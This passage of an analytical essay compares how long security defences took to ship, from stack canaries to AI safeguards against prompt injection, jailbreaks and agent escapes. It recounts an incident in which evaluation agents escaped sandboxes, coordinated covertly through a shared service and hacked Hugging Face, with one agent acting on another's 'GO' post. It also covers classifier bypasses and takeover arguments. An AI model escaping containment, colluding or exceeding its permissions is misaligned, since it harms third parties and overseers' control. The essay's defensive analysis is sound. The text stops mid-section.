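OpenAI's first answer came in April 2024. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with the kernel's privileges. The researchers ranked the sources a model reads, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's below them, and web pages and other outside material at the bottom. They generated examples in which the sources conflicted and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranked one. The model became 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the developer's confidential instructions and over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which the training had not covered. The main drawback was that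 it refused some harmless requests. OpenAI shipped the method three months later in GPT-4o mini.

Such training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but the model can still do so. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that experienced security engineers were misjudging prompt injection because it resembled a problem they had already solved.

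SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database along with its own. Developers can prevent this by sending the website's command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it processes both the same way, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its authority.

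SQL injection is an easier problem than prompt injection, but it still took a long time to address. Attackers had known about it since the 1990s. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, and another decade of breaches then led to better defaults. If prompt injection has no complete cure, it makes sense to limit what a fooled model can do. David C recommends that a model reading text from some party have no more privileges than that party. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger should not control.

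### CaMeL and defences in products

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design along these lines, called CaMeL, in March 2025. It leaves the model as easy to fool as before and puts ordinary software around it. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the latest invoice to the accountant:

1. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
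2. A separate model reads the untrusted documents and returns the values the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending an invoice to an address that came from a stranger's email.

Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. It might still make the reading model return a false address, which is why the labels matter. Like control-flow integrity, the design fixes the permitted paths in advance. It also has a similar gap, because an attacker who stays within the plan can still corrupt its data, for instance by making a summary misleading.

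*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with attacks planted in them. The CaMeL agent completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, against 84% for an undefended agent. It also processed nearly three times as much text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts the design to groups of agents that can pass injections to one another, reports that CaMeL gave much better security than three defences that need less computation: limiting the agent's tools in advance, marking outside text as data, and repeating the user's request after the outside text.

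*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Microsoft's canary stayed useful despite its early bypass. These 12 defences may also remain useful if few attackers adapt to them, but the study did not measure how many do.

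CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee but requires more work from developers. Someone has to write the security policies, and a policy that is too strict blocks legitimate requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a general programming language with features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for the purpose. It also explains that a conventional sandbox is not enough, because if the sandbox lets an agent send email at all, a fooled agent can email a secret. CaMeL instead checks where the contents of each message came from.

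Products have adopted parts of this approach. In December 2025, Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* described the protections for an agent the company was adding to its browser. A second model, which never sees the text of the web pages, checks each proposed action against the user's request and can veto it. Another control extends the idea behind site isolation by limiting which websites the agent can read or act on during a task. By November 2026, OpenAI generally required its employees to use Auto-Review with its programming agent, Codex. Auto-Review looks for risky actions and hands them back to the user, so it can help whether the action came from an injected instruction or the model's own mistake.

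None of this is a general mitigation. In June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reported that prompt injection had been documented in nearly every setting where companies use language models. It also noted that no published method had trained models to follow a hierarchy of more than three or four levels, although real products combine text from more sources than that.

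### Jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting ways to make it ignore its rules. Developers had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and assumed it would do so however users phrased them. A universal jailbreak, which works for almost any forbidden question, is the nearest equivalent of an exploit technique because one discovery serves many purposes.

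For about two years developers mostly responded with more training, which worked better against known jailbreaks than new ones. In January 2025 Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic presented a separate layer of defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case permitted and forbidden. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what was and wasn't allowed, and had a language model generate a large number of examples of each in many languages and styles. They used these to train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answer as it appears. The second can cut off an answer partway through, so an attacker who persuades the main model to comply must also get the answer past this classifier.

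Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its jailbreak classifiers. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to most of the test questions. But that version was too expensive to use and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which was not part of that test, and tried it on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

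A public test of the practical version of the classifiers began on 3 February 2025. Within a week, four participants had got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By the strict measure, the classifiers held for about a week. Anthropic nevertheless turned on classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That decision seems right, since most of the 339 participants in the public test failed.

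Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the earlier system. The first was that the output classifier evaluated an answer without the question, so harmless-looking fragments could get past it. The new classifier evaluates both together. The second was the amount of compute required. A lightweight check based on the main model's internal activity now screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The system needed about a fortieth of the compute of a version that checked every exchange thoroughly, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got full answers to all eight test questions.

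The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts need to defeat such safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. But the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and seven hours of work is only a minor obstacle to a determined group, though a serious one to a casual user. The improvement was also in the subject that developers had worked hardest to protect.

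The table counts in calendar months from September 2022 for prompt injection and December 2022 for jailbreaks.

| Defence | Date | Time since the failure became public |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | | |
| Instruction hierarchy published | April 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| Instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1 year 10 months |
| CaMeL published | March 2025 | 2 years 6 months |
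| General mitigation | None by December 2026 | 4 years 3 months, still running |
| **Jailbreaks** | | |
| Constitutional classifiers published | January 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
| Classifiers in Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| General mitigation | None by December 2026 | 4 years, still running |

The shipping lags for AI mitigations are three and four months, much shorter than those for browsers and operating systems. Most of the AI delay so far is invention lag, whereas the delay for stack overflows, counted from the 1996 tutorial, was mostly shipping lag.

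### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tests its models' abilities by running agents in sandboxes, which serve the same purpose as those in browsers. In July 2026, agents escaped their sandboxes during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents had to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had deliberately run it with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

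ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI had tried had solved. Agents stuck on these rarely gave up. Although they were supposed to work separately, they used a shared internal service as a message board, and they found a way through it to the internet, where they looked for the answers. Most of those involved soon had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

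| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared service fails | 40 |
| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, and agents regain access the same day | 43 |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 46 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation | 54 |
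| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and stricter isolation | 84 |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access | 117 |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its revised measures | 176 |

The early July patch closed one known route and removed stolen passwords, but it still relied on the assumption that agents would not use a shared service to communicate. The patch lasted less than a day. One team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July incident did not know how significant these signs were.

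Prompt injection also contributed. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which is close to what the instruction hierarchy was meant to do.

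Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later, on 21 July, and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

### Two pauses

On 18 August, 38 days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. The post does not give the pause's start date. OpenAI said it had also halted riskier uses of its models in research immediately after the incident. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

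OpenAI used the time to isolate agents more strictly and extend its monitoring. Automated monitors had to examine all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

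OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that much of the protection already existed and that OpenAI had not applied it to its own tests.

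The new isolation failed 33 days after the August announcement. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run.

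Monitoring worked better than isolation. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

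OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. However, its statement at the time suggests that it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that decision on or just after 25 September. The company told reporters that it expected to have to pause again. Three days after the decision on the wider pause became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run, but said these arguments could not yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

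### The November measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company now does at each stage of a model's development. OpenAI trains its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet. Three barriers enforce this: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a boundary that isolates the whole computer cluster. Teams of OpenAI's own strongest models continually try to break out. These details come from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI added two independent blocks after the September failure.

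OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so researchers do not each have to build a stop button into their experiments, and if the system fails, the models stop too. In September, stopping the run took about 250 times as long, counted from when a person had seen the alert. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to intervene.

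These measures came just under six months after the first unauthorised internet access in May, a little over four months after the break-in and 59 days after the September failure. OpenAI invented few of the components, as sandboxes, virtual machines and disconnected networks are all old. Most of the work was rebuilding its research systems to use them consistently, much as Mozilla had to rebuild Firefox before it could sandbox web pages.

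The mitigation is still partial. The offline rule applies to training, but models that employees use for everyday work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. For these models, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. By early December the November controls had been public for less than three weeks, less time than the August measures lasted. They also cover only OpenAI, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

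The public dates probably miss earlier failures. TechSpot also describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June 2026. The authorities learned of it only in September.

### Hosted models and released weights

Most people use the strongest models through the developer's servers, so a safeguard updated there applies to every user's next message. The coverage lag can be close to zero because a new jailbreak classifier doesn't require anyone to recompile a program or buy a new phone.

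Hosting a model also lets its developer act on attempts that its classifiers miss. OpenAI searches for misuse afterwards and can link suspicious activity across accounts. It gives only vetted people access to its most dangerous hacking and biology capabilities.

The advantage is smaller for prompt injection. A model's developer can retrain it, but the companies that build agents on it decide which tools those agents have. To adopt a defense like CaMeL, each company would have to redesign its product, which is likely to take as long as other fixes that depend on outside companies changing their software.

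Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can later release a safer version, but it cannot delete or update the copies people already have. A classifier on the developer's servers does not protect a model running on someone else's. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but the owner of a copy can train them away. Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

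Updates to downloaded models can still help against prompt injection, because the person running the model is the likely victim and has a reason to install them. But a jailbreak safeguard is meant to stop the person running the model, who will keep the old copy.

After the July incident, OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible because it had never released them. It warned in August that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. OpenAI's November measures came almost six months after the first unauthorised internet access. If the estimate holds, people will be able to download models as capable as the one that broke into Hugging Face at about the time OpenAI has learned how to contain it,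 and each person who downloads one will have to arrange their own containment.

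## What made some delays long and others short

The wait for a default-on defence ranged from zero years to more than eighteen. In the table, an asterisk marks a date or interval that people could reasonably dispute. Where several desktop systems adopted a defence, the table usually gives the date Windows turned it on by default, because most people used Windows.

| Attack and defence | Technique public | First working defence | First default-on release | Total lag | Holding time |
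|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflows: canaries | November 1996* | December 1997 | August 2004 | 7 years 9 months | 1 day to 2 years 5 months* |
| Stack overflows: non-executable memory | November 1996* | November 1996 | August 2004 | 7 years 9 months | 4 months |
| Return-to-libc: address randomization | August 1997 | July 2001 | January 2007 | 9 years 5 months | 5 months |
| Code reuse: checks on calls | August 1997* | 2005 | November 2014 | 17 years 3 months | 4 months |
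| Return-oriented programming: checks on returns | 2007 | October 2016* | September 2018 | 11 years | 5 months |
| Null pointers in the kernel: no stray access to programs' memory | March 2007* | July or August 2006 | December 2012* | 5 years 9 months | Not dated |
| Browser takeovers: sandbox | January 1998* | July 1996* | January 2007 | 9 years | Not dated |
| iMessage takeovers: BlastDoor | December 2019* | September 2020 | September 2020 | 9 months | 5 to 11 months |
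| Meltdown: separate kernel page tables | January 2018 | May 2017 | About January 2018 | About zero | 7 months |
| Spectre: site isolation | January 2018* | Before 2018, for extensions | July 2018 | 6 months | Not dated |
| Spectre variant 1: general defence | January 2018 | None | None by September 2025 | 7 years 8 months, open | – |
| Use-after-free: heap isolation | March 2007* | 2013* | 2013 | About 6 years | At most 1 year |
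| Use-after-free: memory tagging | March 2007* | 2019 | September 2025 | 18 years 6 months | 8 months |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | Partial | None general by December 2026 | 4 years 3 months, open | – |
| Jailbreaks | December 2022 | Partial | None general by December 2026 | 4 years, open | About 1 week (classifiers) |
| AI agents escaping containment | July 2026* | Partial | None complete by December 2026 | 5 months, open | 33 days (August measures) |

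Most of the asterisks mark delays that depend on which event starts the count. Counting stack overflows from the 1988 worm adds eight years, while counting code reuse from Shacham's 2007 paper removes ten. The figure for canaries is a range because it depends on what counts as a bypass. Newsham posted objections to StackGuard the day after its release, but Meer dates a published technique for defeating it to May 2000.

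### Invention against shipping

The stack-overflow cases suggest that engineers invent defences quickly and vendors ship them slowly. That holds for eight of the twelve completed cases.

| Defence | Invention lag | Shipping lag |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 1 year 1 month | 6 years 8 months |
| Non-executable memory | 11 days | 7 years 9 months |
| Address randomization | 3 years 11 months | 5 years 6 months |
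| Checks on calls | About 8 years | About 9 years |
| Checks on returns | About 9 years | 1 year 11 months |
| No stray kernel access to programs' memory | Minus 7 months | 6 years 4 months |
| Browser sandbox | Minus 1 year 6 months | 10 years 6 months |
| BlastDoor | 9 months | None |
| Separate kernel page tables | Minus 8 months | 8 months |
| Site isolation | Below zero | Over 6 months |
| Heap isolation | About 6 years | About zero |
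| Memory tagging | About 12 years | About 6 years |

Shipping makes up just under 60% of the total lag. The figure is rough, partly because some attacks appear in two rows, and it depends on what counts as a working defence. One version of Abadi and colleagues' 2005 design checked returns against a shadow stack, but Szekeres and colleagues put its average slowdown at 21% and its worst at 56%. If that version counts, the delay in checking returns was all shipping lag, and the overall share rises to about 70%. Dating the first working defence to 2016 seems fairer to vendors, who could hardly have slowed every program by a fifth.

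The claim fails for memory tagging, which took twelve years to reach even a first specification. It also seems to fail for heap isolation, though less clearly. Szekeres and colleagues describe Cling, a research allocator that reused an address only for objects of the same type and added little runtime or memory overhead, so part of those six years may have been a delay in shipping. The claim fails for prompt injection too, because nobody has a general defence to ship.

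Defenders can invent mitigations very quickly when they already maintain the code. In 2011, after researchers presented a way around some of the kernel protections in PaX and grsecurity, the projects' developers wrote, tested and released several countermeasures in little more than a week.

### The price in speed

In a 2013 survey, Szekeres and colleagues found that defences slowing programs by more than roughly 10% rarely came into wide use. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences reflected that view. The survey's own figures suggest that the real limit was lower still.

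| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | About 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomization, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Shadow stack in software | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomization, whole program on 32-bit Linux | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity with a shadow stack | 21% | 56% | No |
| Complete memory safety for C | 116% | 300% | No |

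The figures come from different machines and test programs, so small differences mean little. But every defence in use slowed programs very little on average, and the software shadow stack, with a 5% slowdown, had not shipped. It is therefore safer to conclude that almost nothing shipped above 10% than that vendors would accept a defence below it. To avoid the 10% slowdown, most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed address, which gave attackers some code they could always find.

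An emergency can make vendors accept a larger slowdown. In April 2007, in an exchange that grsecurity published, PaX's author explained why PaX did not give the kernel its own page tables. Red Hat had offered this in some of its Linux products to make more memory available to programs, but it was so slow that for PaX "it wasn't even on the table". Kernel page-table isolation uses much the same idea. Newer processors had reduced the slowdown by 2018, but isolation still slowed one Linux developer's older server by about 10%. The makers of every major operating system shipped it anyway because of Meltdown.

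AI developers have also accepted higher overhead, such as a fifth to a quarter more computing for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring of its research agents. These companies pay for the extra computing on their own servers, whereas Microsoft would have slowed down computers its customers had already bought.

### Compatibility and new processors

Some defences failed for reasons other than speed. Cowan and colleagues designed PointGuard, which encrypted every pointer in memory and decrypted it just before use. Szekeres and colleagues think the main reason it never spread was that it didn't work with existing source code or compiled programs.

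Shared libraries caused a similar problem for control-flow integrity. Mapping a program's legitimate jumps exactly requires analyzing all its code at once. That is practical for some kernels, whose makers compile everything together, but an ordinary program loads libraries that other people compiled and may later replace. The workable alternative was a looser rule like the one Microsoft adopted.

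The survey also reports that most industry experts thought it impractical to change source code by hand to add a defence. Google later showed with MiraclePtr, and Apple with typed allocation in its kernel, that companies could do this in their own code. The experts were broadly right about other developers' code, which is why Microsoft so often left those developers to opt in.

Szekeres and colleagues left new hardware out of their comparison because they considered it unrealistic to add features to processors. Phones and PCs have since gained pointer authentication, shadow stacks and memory tagging. A check in the processor slows programs very little, so hardware can make a defence practical when it would be too slow in software, but users can't have it until new devices ship. Getting from specification to product took about two years for pointer authentication, four for Intel's shadow stack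 and six for memory tagging, and then people had to buy the devices.

### Waiting for a disaster

Microsoft could have shipped canaries years before 2004 but made them a priority only after worms took down its customers' networks. KAISER went unused until Meltdown. Brad Spengler, who develops grsecurity, told a Linux security conference in 2010 that only public exploits changed how people saw security.

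Spengler argued that the exploits published in 2009 showed how bad Linux kernel security had always been, not that it had suddenly become worse. Stronger default protections followed their publication.

Without that pressure, people can forget a known flaw. One example is that a program's stack and heap can grow until they collide. According to grsecurity's *An Ancient Kernel Hole is (Not) Closed* (2017), a Linux developer wrote a patch for this in 2004, at least two versions of SUSE's Linux included the patch, and a researcher explained the problem fully at a conference in 2005. In June 2017, the makers of several operating systems were keeping the same problem secret while they prepared fixes, as they would for a new discovery.

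Companies sometimes add mitigations without a disaster to prompt them, however. Google began site isolation in 2013, almost five years before Spectre, and Apple released BlastDoor after a researcher's demonstration. Both companies controlled most of the code they needed to change, so they could act on a warning without persuading anyone else.

### UDEREF, a defence that came first

PaX's UDEREF is the clearest case of a defence that preceded the public attack. It dealt with kernel bugs such as the null-pointer errors that attackers were privately exploiting by 2006.

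A kernel often has to read or write a program's memory, for instance to deliver a file's contents. On 32-bit x86 processors it could do so at any time, because most operating systems kept the kernel and the program in one address space. If a bug made the kernel follow a bad pointer into the program's memory, the kernel would treat whatever the program had put there as kernel data. A null pointer pointed to the lowest address in that memory.

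UDEREF used the processor's segment limits to start the kernel's data region above the program's memory, so a stray kernel access to that memory raised an error. Functions that legitimately copied data to or from a program lifted the restriction during the copy, and the PaX author found it hard to track down all of these functions. The author had first seen the technique in Windows 95, which used it to catch null pointers in ordinary programs. Early versions of Linux had also used segments to separate programs from the kernel, but its developers later dropped the arrangement.

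In normal use, a PaX kernel with UDEREF was only slightly slower than a standard one. Compiling a kernel did not take measurably longer, but a test that made one trivial request to the kernel ten million times took about 38% longer.

UDEREF's exact release date is uncertain, but *UDEREF case study* (Spengler, 2006) shows that somebody was using it by 24 August 2006. On 3 March 2007, Spengler published what he believed to be the first public exploit of a null pointer dereference in the Linux kernel, which he had written in August 2006 (*On exploiting null ptr derefs, disabling SELinux, and silently fixed Linux vulns*, Spengler, 2007). Michal Zalewski, another security researcher, replied the same day that attackers could hardly ever exploit such errors on modern computers.

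Zalewski (2007), in *On exploiting null ptr derefs, disabling SELinux, and silently fixed Linux vulns*, still doubted the danger about seven months after PaX users had a defence against it.

The private attacks would explain why the work was urgent. The PaX author described a broader aim, to stop the kernel from accidentally trusting program memory, which would explain why UDEREF covered more than null pointers.

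Few people benefited, because users had to install PaX themselves. In *The rest of the vmsplice() exploit story*, Spengler, writing as spender (2008), expected that standard Linux would never accept UDEREF because it relied on segments. Linux instead gained a simpler guard in 2007 that kept programs from using the lowest addresses, but attackers had bypassed it by 2009. OpenBSD blocked null-pointer attacks in November 2008. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *NULL-deref in kernel-land to code execution*, at least three OpenBSD developers had known of the method for about two years but had spent the time looking for a more elegant solution.

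The 64-bit x86 processors that followed lacked the segment limits UDEREF needed. The replacement, described in grsecurity's *Announcing UDEREF/amd64*, was much slower because it had to rearrange a program's memory each time the program called the kernel. Intel disclosed a processor feature with the same purpose in 2012, six years after UDEREF (PaX Team, 2012, *Supervisor Mode Access Prevention*). Intel engineer H. Peter Anvin posted the Linux code that September (Anvin, 2012, *x86*), and isopenbsdsecu.re's *SMAP, SMEP and their friends* dates the first Linux release with it to December. Software support took about three months, compared with six years for the processor feature.

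### Why defences fail when their assumptions change

UDEREF's trouble on 64-bit processors is an example of fragility. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) defines fragility as a defence's tendency to fail when an assumption about its setting, its attackers or its neighbouring defences proves false or only partly true.

Defences that work well alone can leave a program exposed when combined. Researchers found that rewriting part of a C program in Rust could make it less safe if the program already had control-flow integrity. An error in the remaining C code could overwrite a code pointer belonging to the Rust part, and neither protection stopped the attack.

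Jacobs and colleagues blame the habit of judging each defence against a threat its designers chose. They propose instead to map everything an attacker might do. Each point on the map is a capability, such as knowing where the code lies or being able to change a pointer, and each line is an action that leads from one capability to another. A defence removes some of the lines, and a computer can then find any remaining route to the attacker's goal before an attacker does.

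This should catch many failures like the bypasses that defeated mitigations after four or five months, since several of those used known routes. It would not have caught Meltdown, because the map covers memory corruption. Its makers drew it from published attacks and defences, and they acknowledge that no such map can be complete.

### Graphics processors and firmware

Jacobs and colleagues also warn about moving old defences to new hardware. Nvidia's graphics processors, which run AI models, are probably prone to the same kinds of memory error as ordinary processors. But they lack basic protections, such as non-executable memory, that have been standard on ordinary processors for more than two decades. A defence whose designers assumed memory would be non-executable may therefore protect much less on a graphics processor.

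Coverage is also poor in firmware, the code that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Binarly's *Missing Mitigations* (2025) describes a scan of 5,477 recent firmware images from all the major makers. Only 52 contained any canaries, and 9.38% had a correct policy for non-executable memory. Apart from one network-startup program, no firmware for x86 computers had canaries, 21 years after Windows XP Service Pack 2 was released.

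Inherited defaults explain the missing canaries better than performance does, because canaries add almost no overhead. Most firmware makers build on the same reference code, which had canaries turned off for nearly all processors until February 2025, and Binarly found that makers rarely change its defaults. Arm firmware supports this explanation, since the reference code sets the non-executable policy correctly for Arm and every Arm image in the scan had that policy.

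Turning a defence on by default was not always enough, however. The reference code has included a defence against one speculative attack since 2018, on by default, yet 13% of the relevant images lacked it entirely. Some canaries that shipped were useless because their value was fixed and predictable or because the program did nothing when the check failed. Binarly sells the scanning tool it used, and it counted images rather than computers in use, but neither fact can explain a gap this large.

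### Did the mitigations fail or succeed?

Wherever the table dates how long a protection held, the time is short. Szekeres and colleagues wrote in 2013 that attackers could defeat all the protections then deployed, and they list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past both non-executable memory and address randomization. On this reading, defenders worked for decades on protections that held for only months.

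The same six exploits also support the opposite reading. Each needed a way to leak an address before it could take control, and five relied on running a script inside the target program, whereas an attacker in 1996 needed neither. The goal in Spengler's 2010 talk was, from the start, to make attacks harder, and PaX Team (2012), in *20 Years of PaX*, described address randomization as a "stopgap measure" that had made exploits less reliable. In a later summary, grsecurity credits such simple defences with years of widespread effect on exploitation but adds that this period is nearly over.

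The second reading seems closer to the truth for mass attacks, since a worm needs an exploit that works on many machines without adjustment. It is less convincing for attacks by customers of spyware companies, who can pay for a chain of exploits and need it to work on only a few phones. But both judgements rest on individual cases, and there seems to be no long-run count of successful attacks by exploit class.

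Such a count would help show which reading is right. If mitigations failed, attacks of a given class should have returned to their old level once a bypass was public, rather than staying down as they should have if mitigations succeeded. A fall alone would not show that mitigations worked, because attackers may have switched to phishing or developers may have removed the bugs. A fairer test would be to turn a mitigation on for a random half of a group of similar computers and compare infections. Attacks are so rare that this would need a very large number of computers, and a vendor would have to leave half of them without the mitigation for a while.

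Exploit prices are easier to collect, but they rise with demand as well as difficulty. It would be more informative to measure how long the same attacker needs to exploit the same bug with and without a mitigation. Human teams cannot do this cleanly, because they remember what they learned on the first attempt. An AI model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so a laboratory could run hundreds of attempts under each condition and measure how much work the mitigation added. The result would apply only to that model and those bugs. The same mitigation might slow a spyware company with years of private research much less.

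## What the delays imply where a failure may not be survivable

The worms of the early 2000s did serious damage, but the organisations they hit recovered, and Microsoft improved its defences. Those failures were survivable, meaning the people they harmed, or society as a whole, could still learn from them and install a defence. Some AI researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system could fail in a way that leaves no chance to do this.

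### The argument in premises

1. A reactive defence needs a failure, or at least a demonstration of one, to react to.
2. The defence arrives after a lag, during which the same kind of failure can happen again.
3. Some failures of very capable AI systems might leave nobody able to build the defence.
4. Relying on reactive defences for such systems therefore risks a loss that nobody can reverse.

The history of browsers and operating systems strongly supports the premise about lag. It mostly supports the first premise too, although KAISER and PaX's null-pointer defence existed before the public attacks they blocked. It provides no evidence that a failure could end the chance to learn, because none of the attacks came close to doing so. The argument depends mostly on this last premise, which needs support from other evidence.

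The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), distinguishes endurable disasters from terminal ones. Societies learned to manage epidemics, industrial accidents and wars by trial and error, because enough people survived each one to apply the lessons. For a disaster that would destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable" and says people must anticipate the threat and pay for prevention in advance. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Only calculation could settle that question safely, because nobody would have survived to learn from a test that ignited it.

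*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about AI. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky argues that developers must solve it on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if they get it wrong. He allows that ordinary science might solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

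*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the problem to computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. A program can behave correctly in almost every case and still be insecure, because an intelligent opponent will search for the exceptions. The security comparison seems apt, but software makers had decades to fail and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to get no second try once a system is powerful enough.

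*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, explains why they expect a fatal failure. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals, and that current methods will probably give them the wrong goals. They also expect little time between harmless and dangerous systems. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times a day, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly a system could overpower a society.

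### How the lag affects the chance of survival

A simple formula illustrates how much the length of the lag could matter, though it is not a forecast. Suppose AI systems fail at random, r times a year on average, and each failure has a chance p of being fatal, meaning that nobody can recover from it. Fatal failures then occur at an average rate of r × p a year, and the chance of getting through a lag of L years without one is e^(−r × p × L).

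With ten failures a year, the results are as follows.

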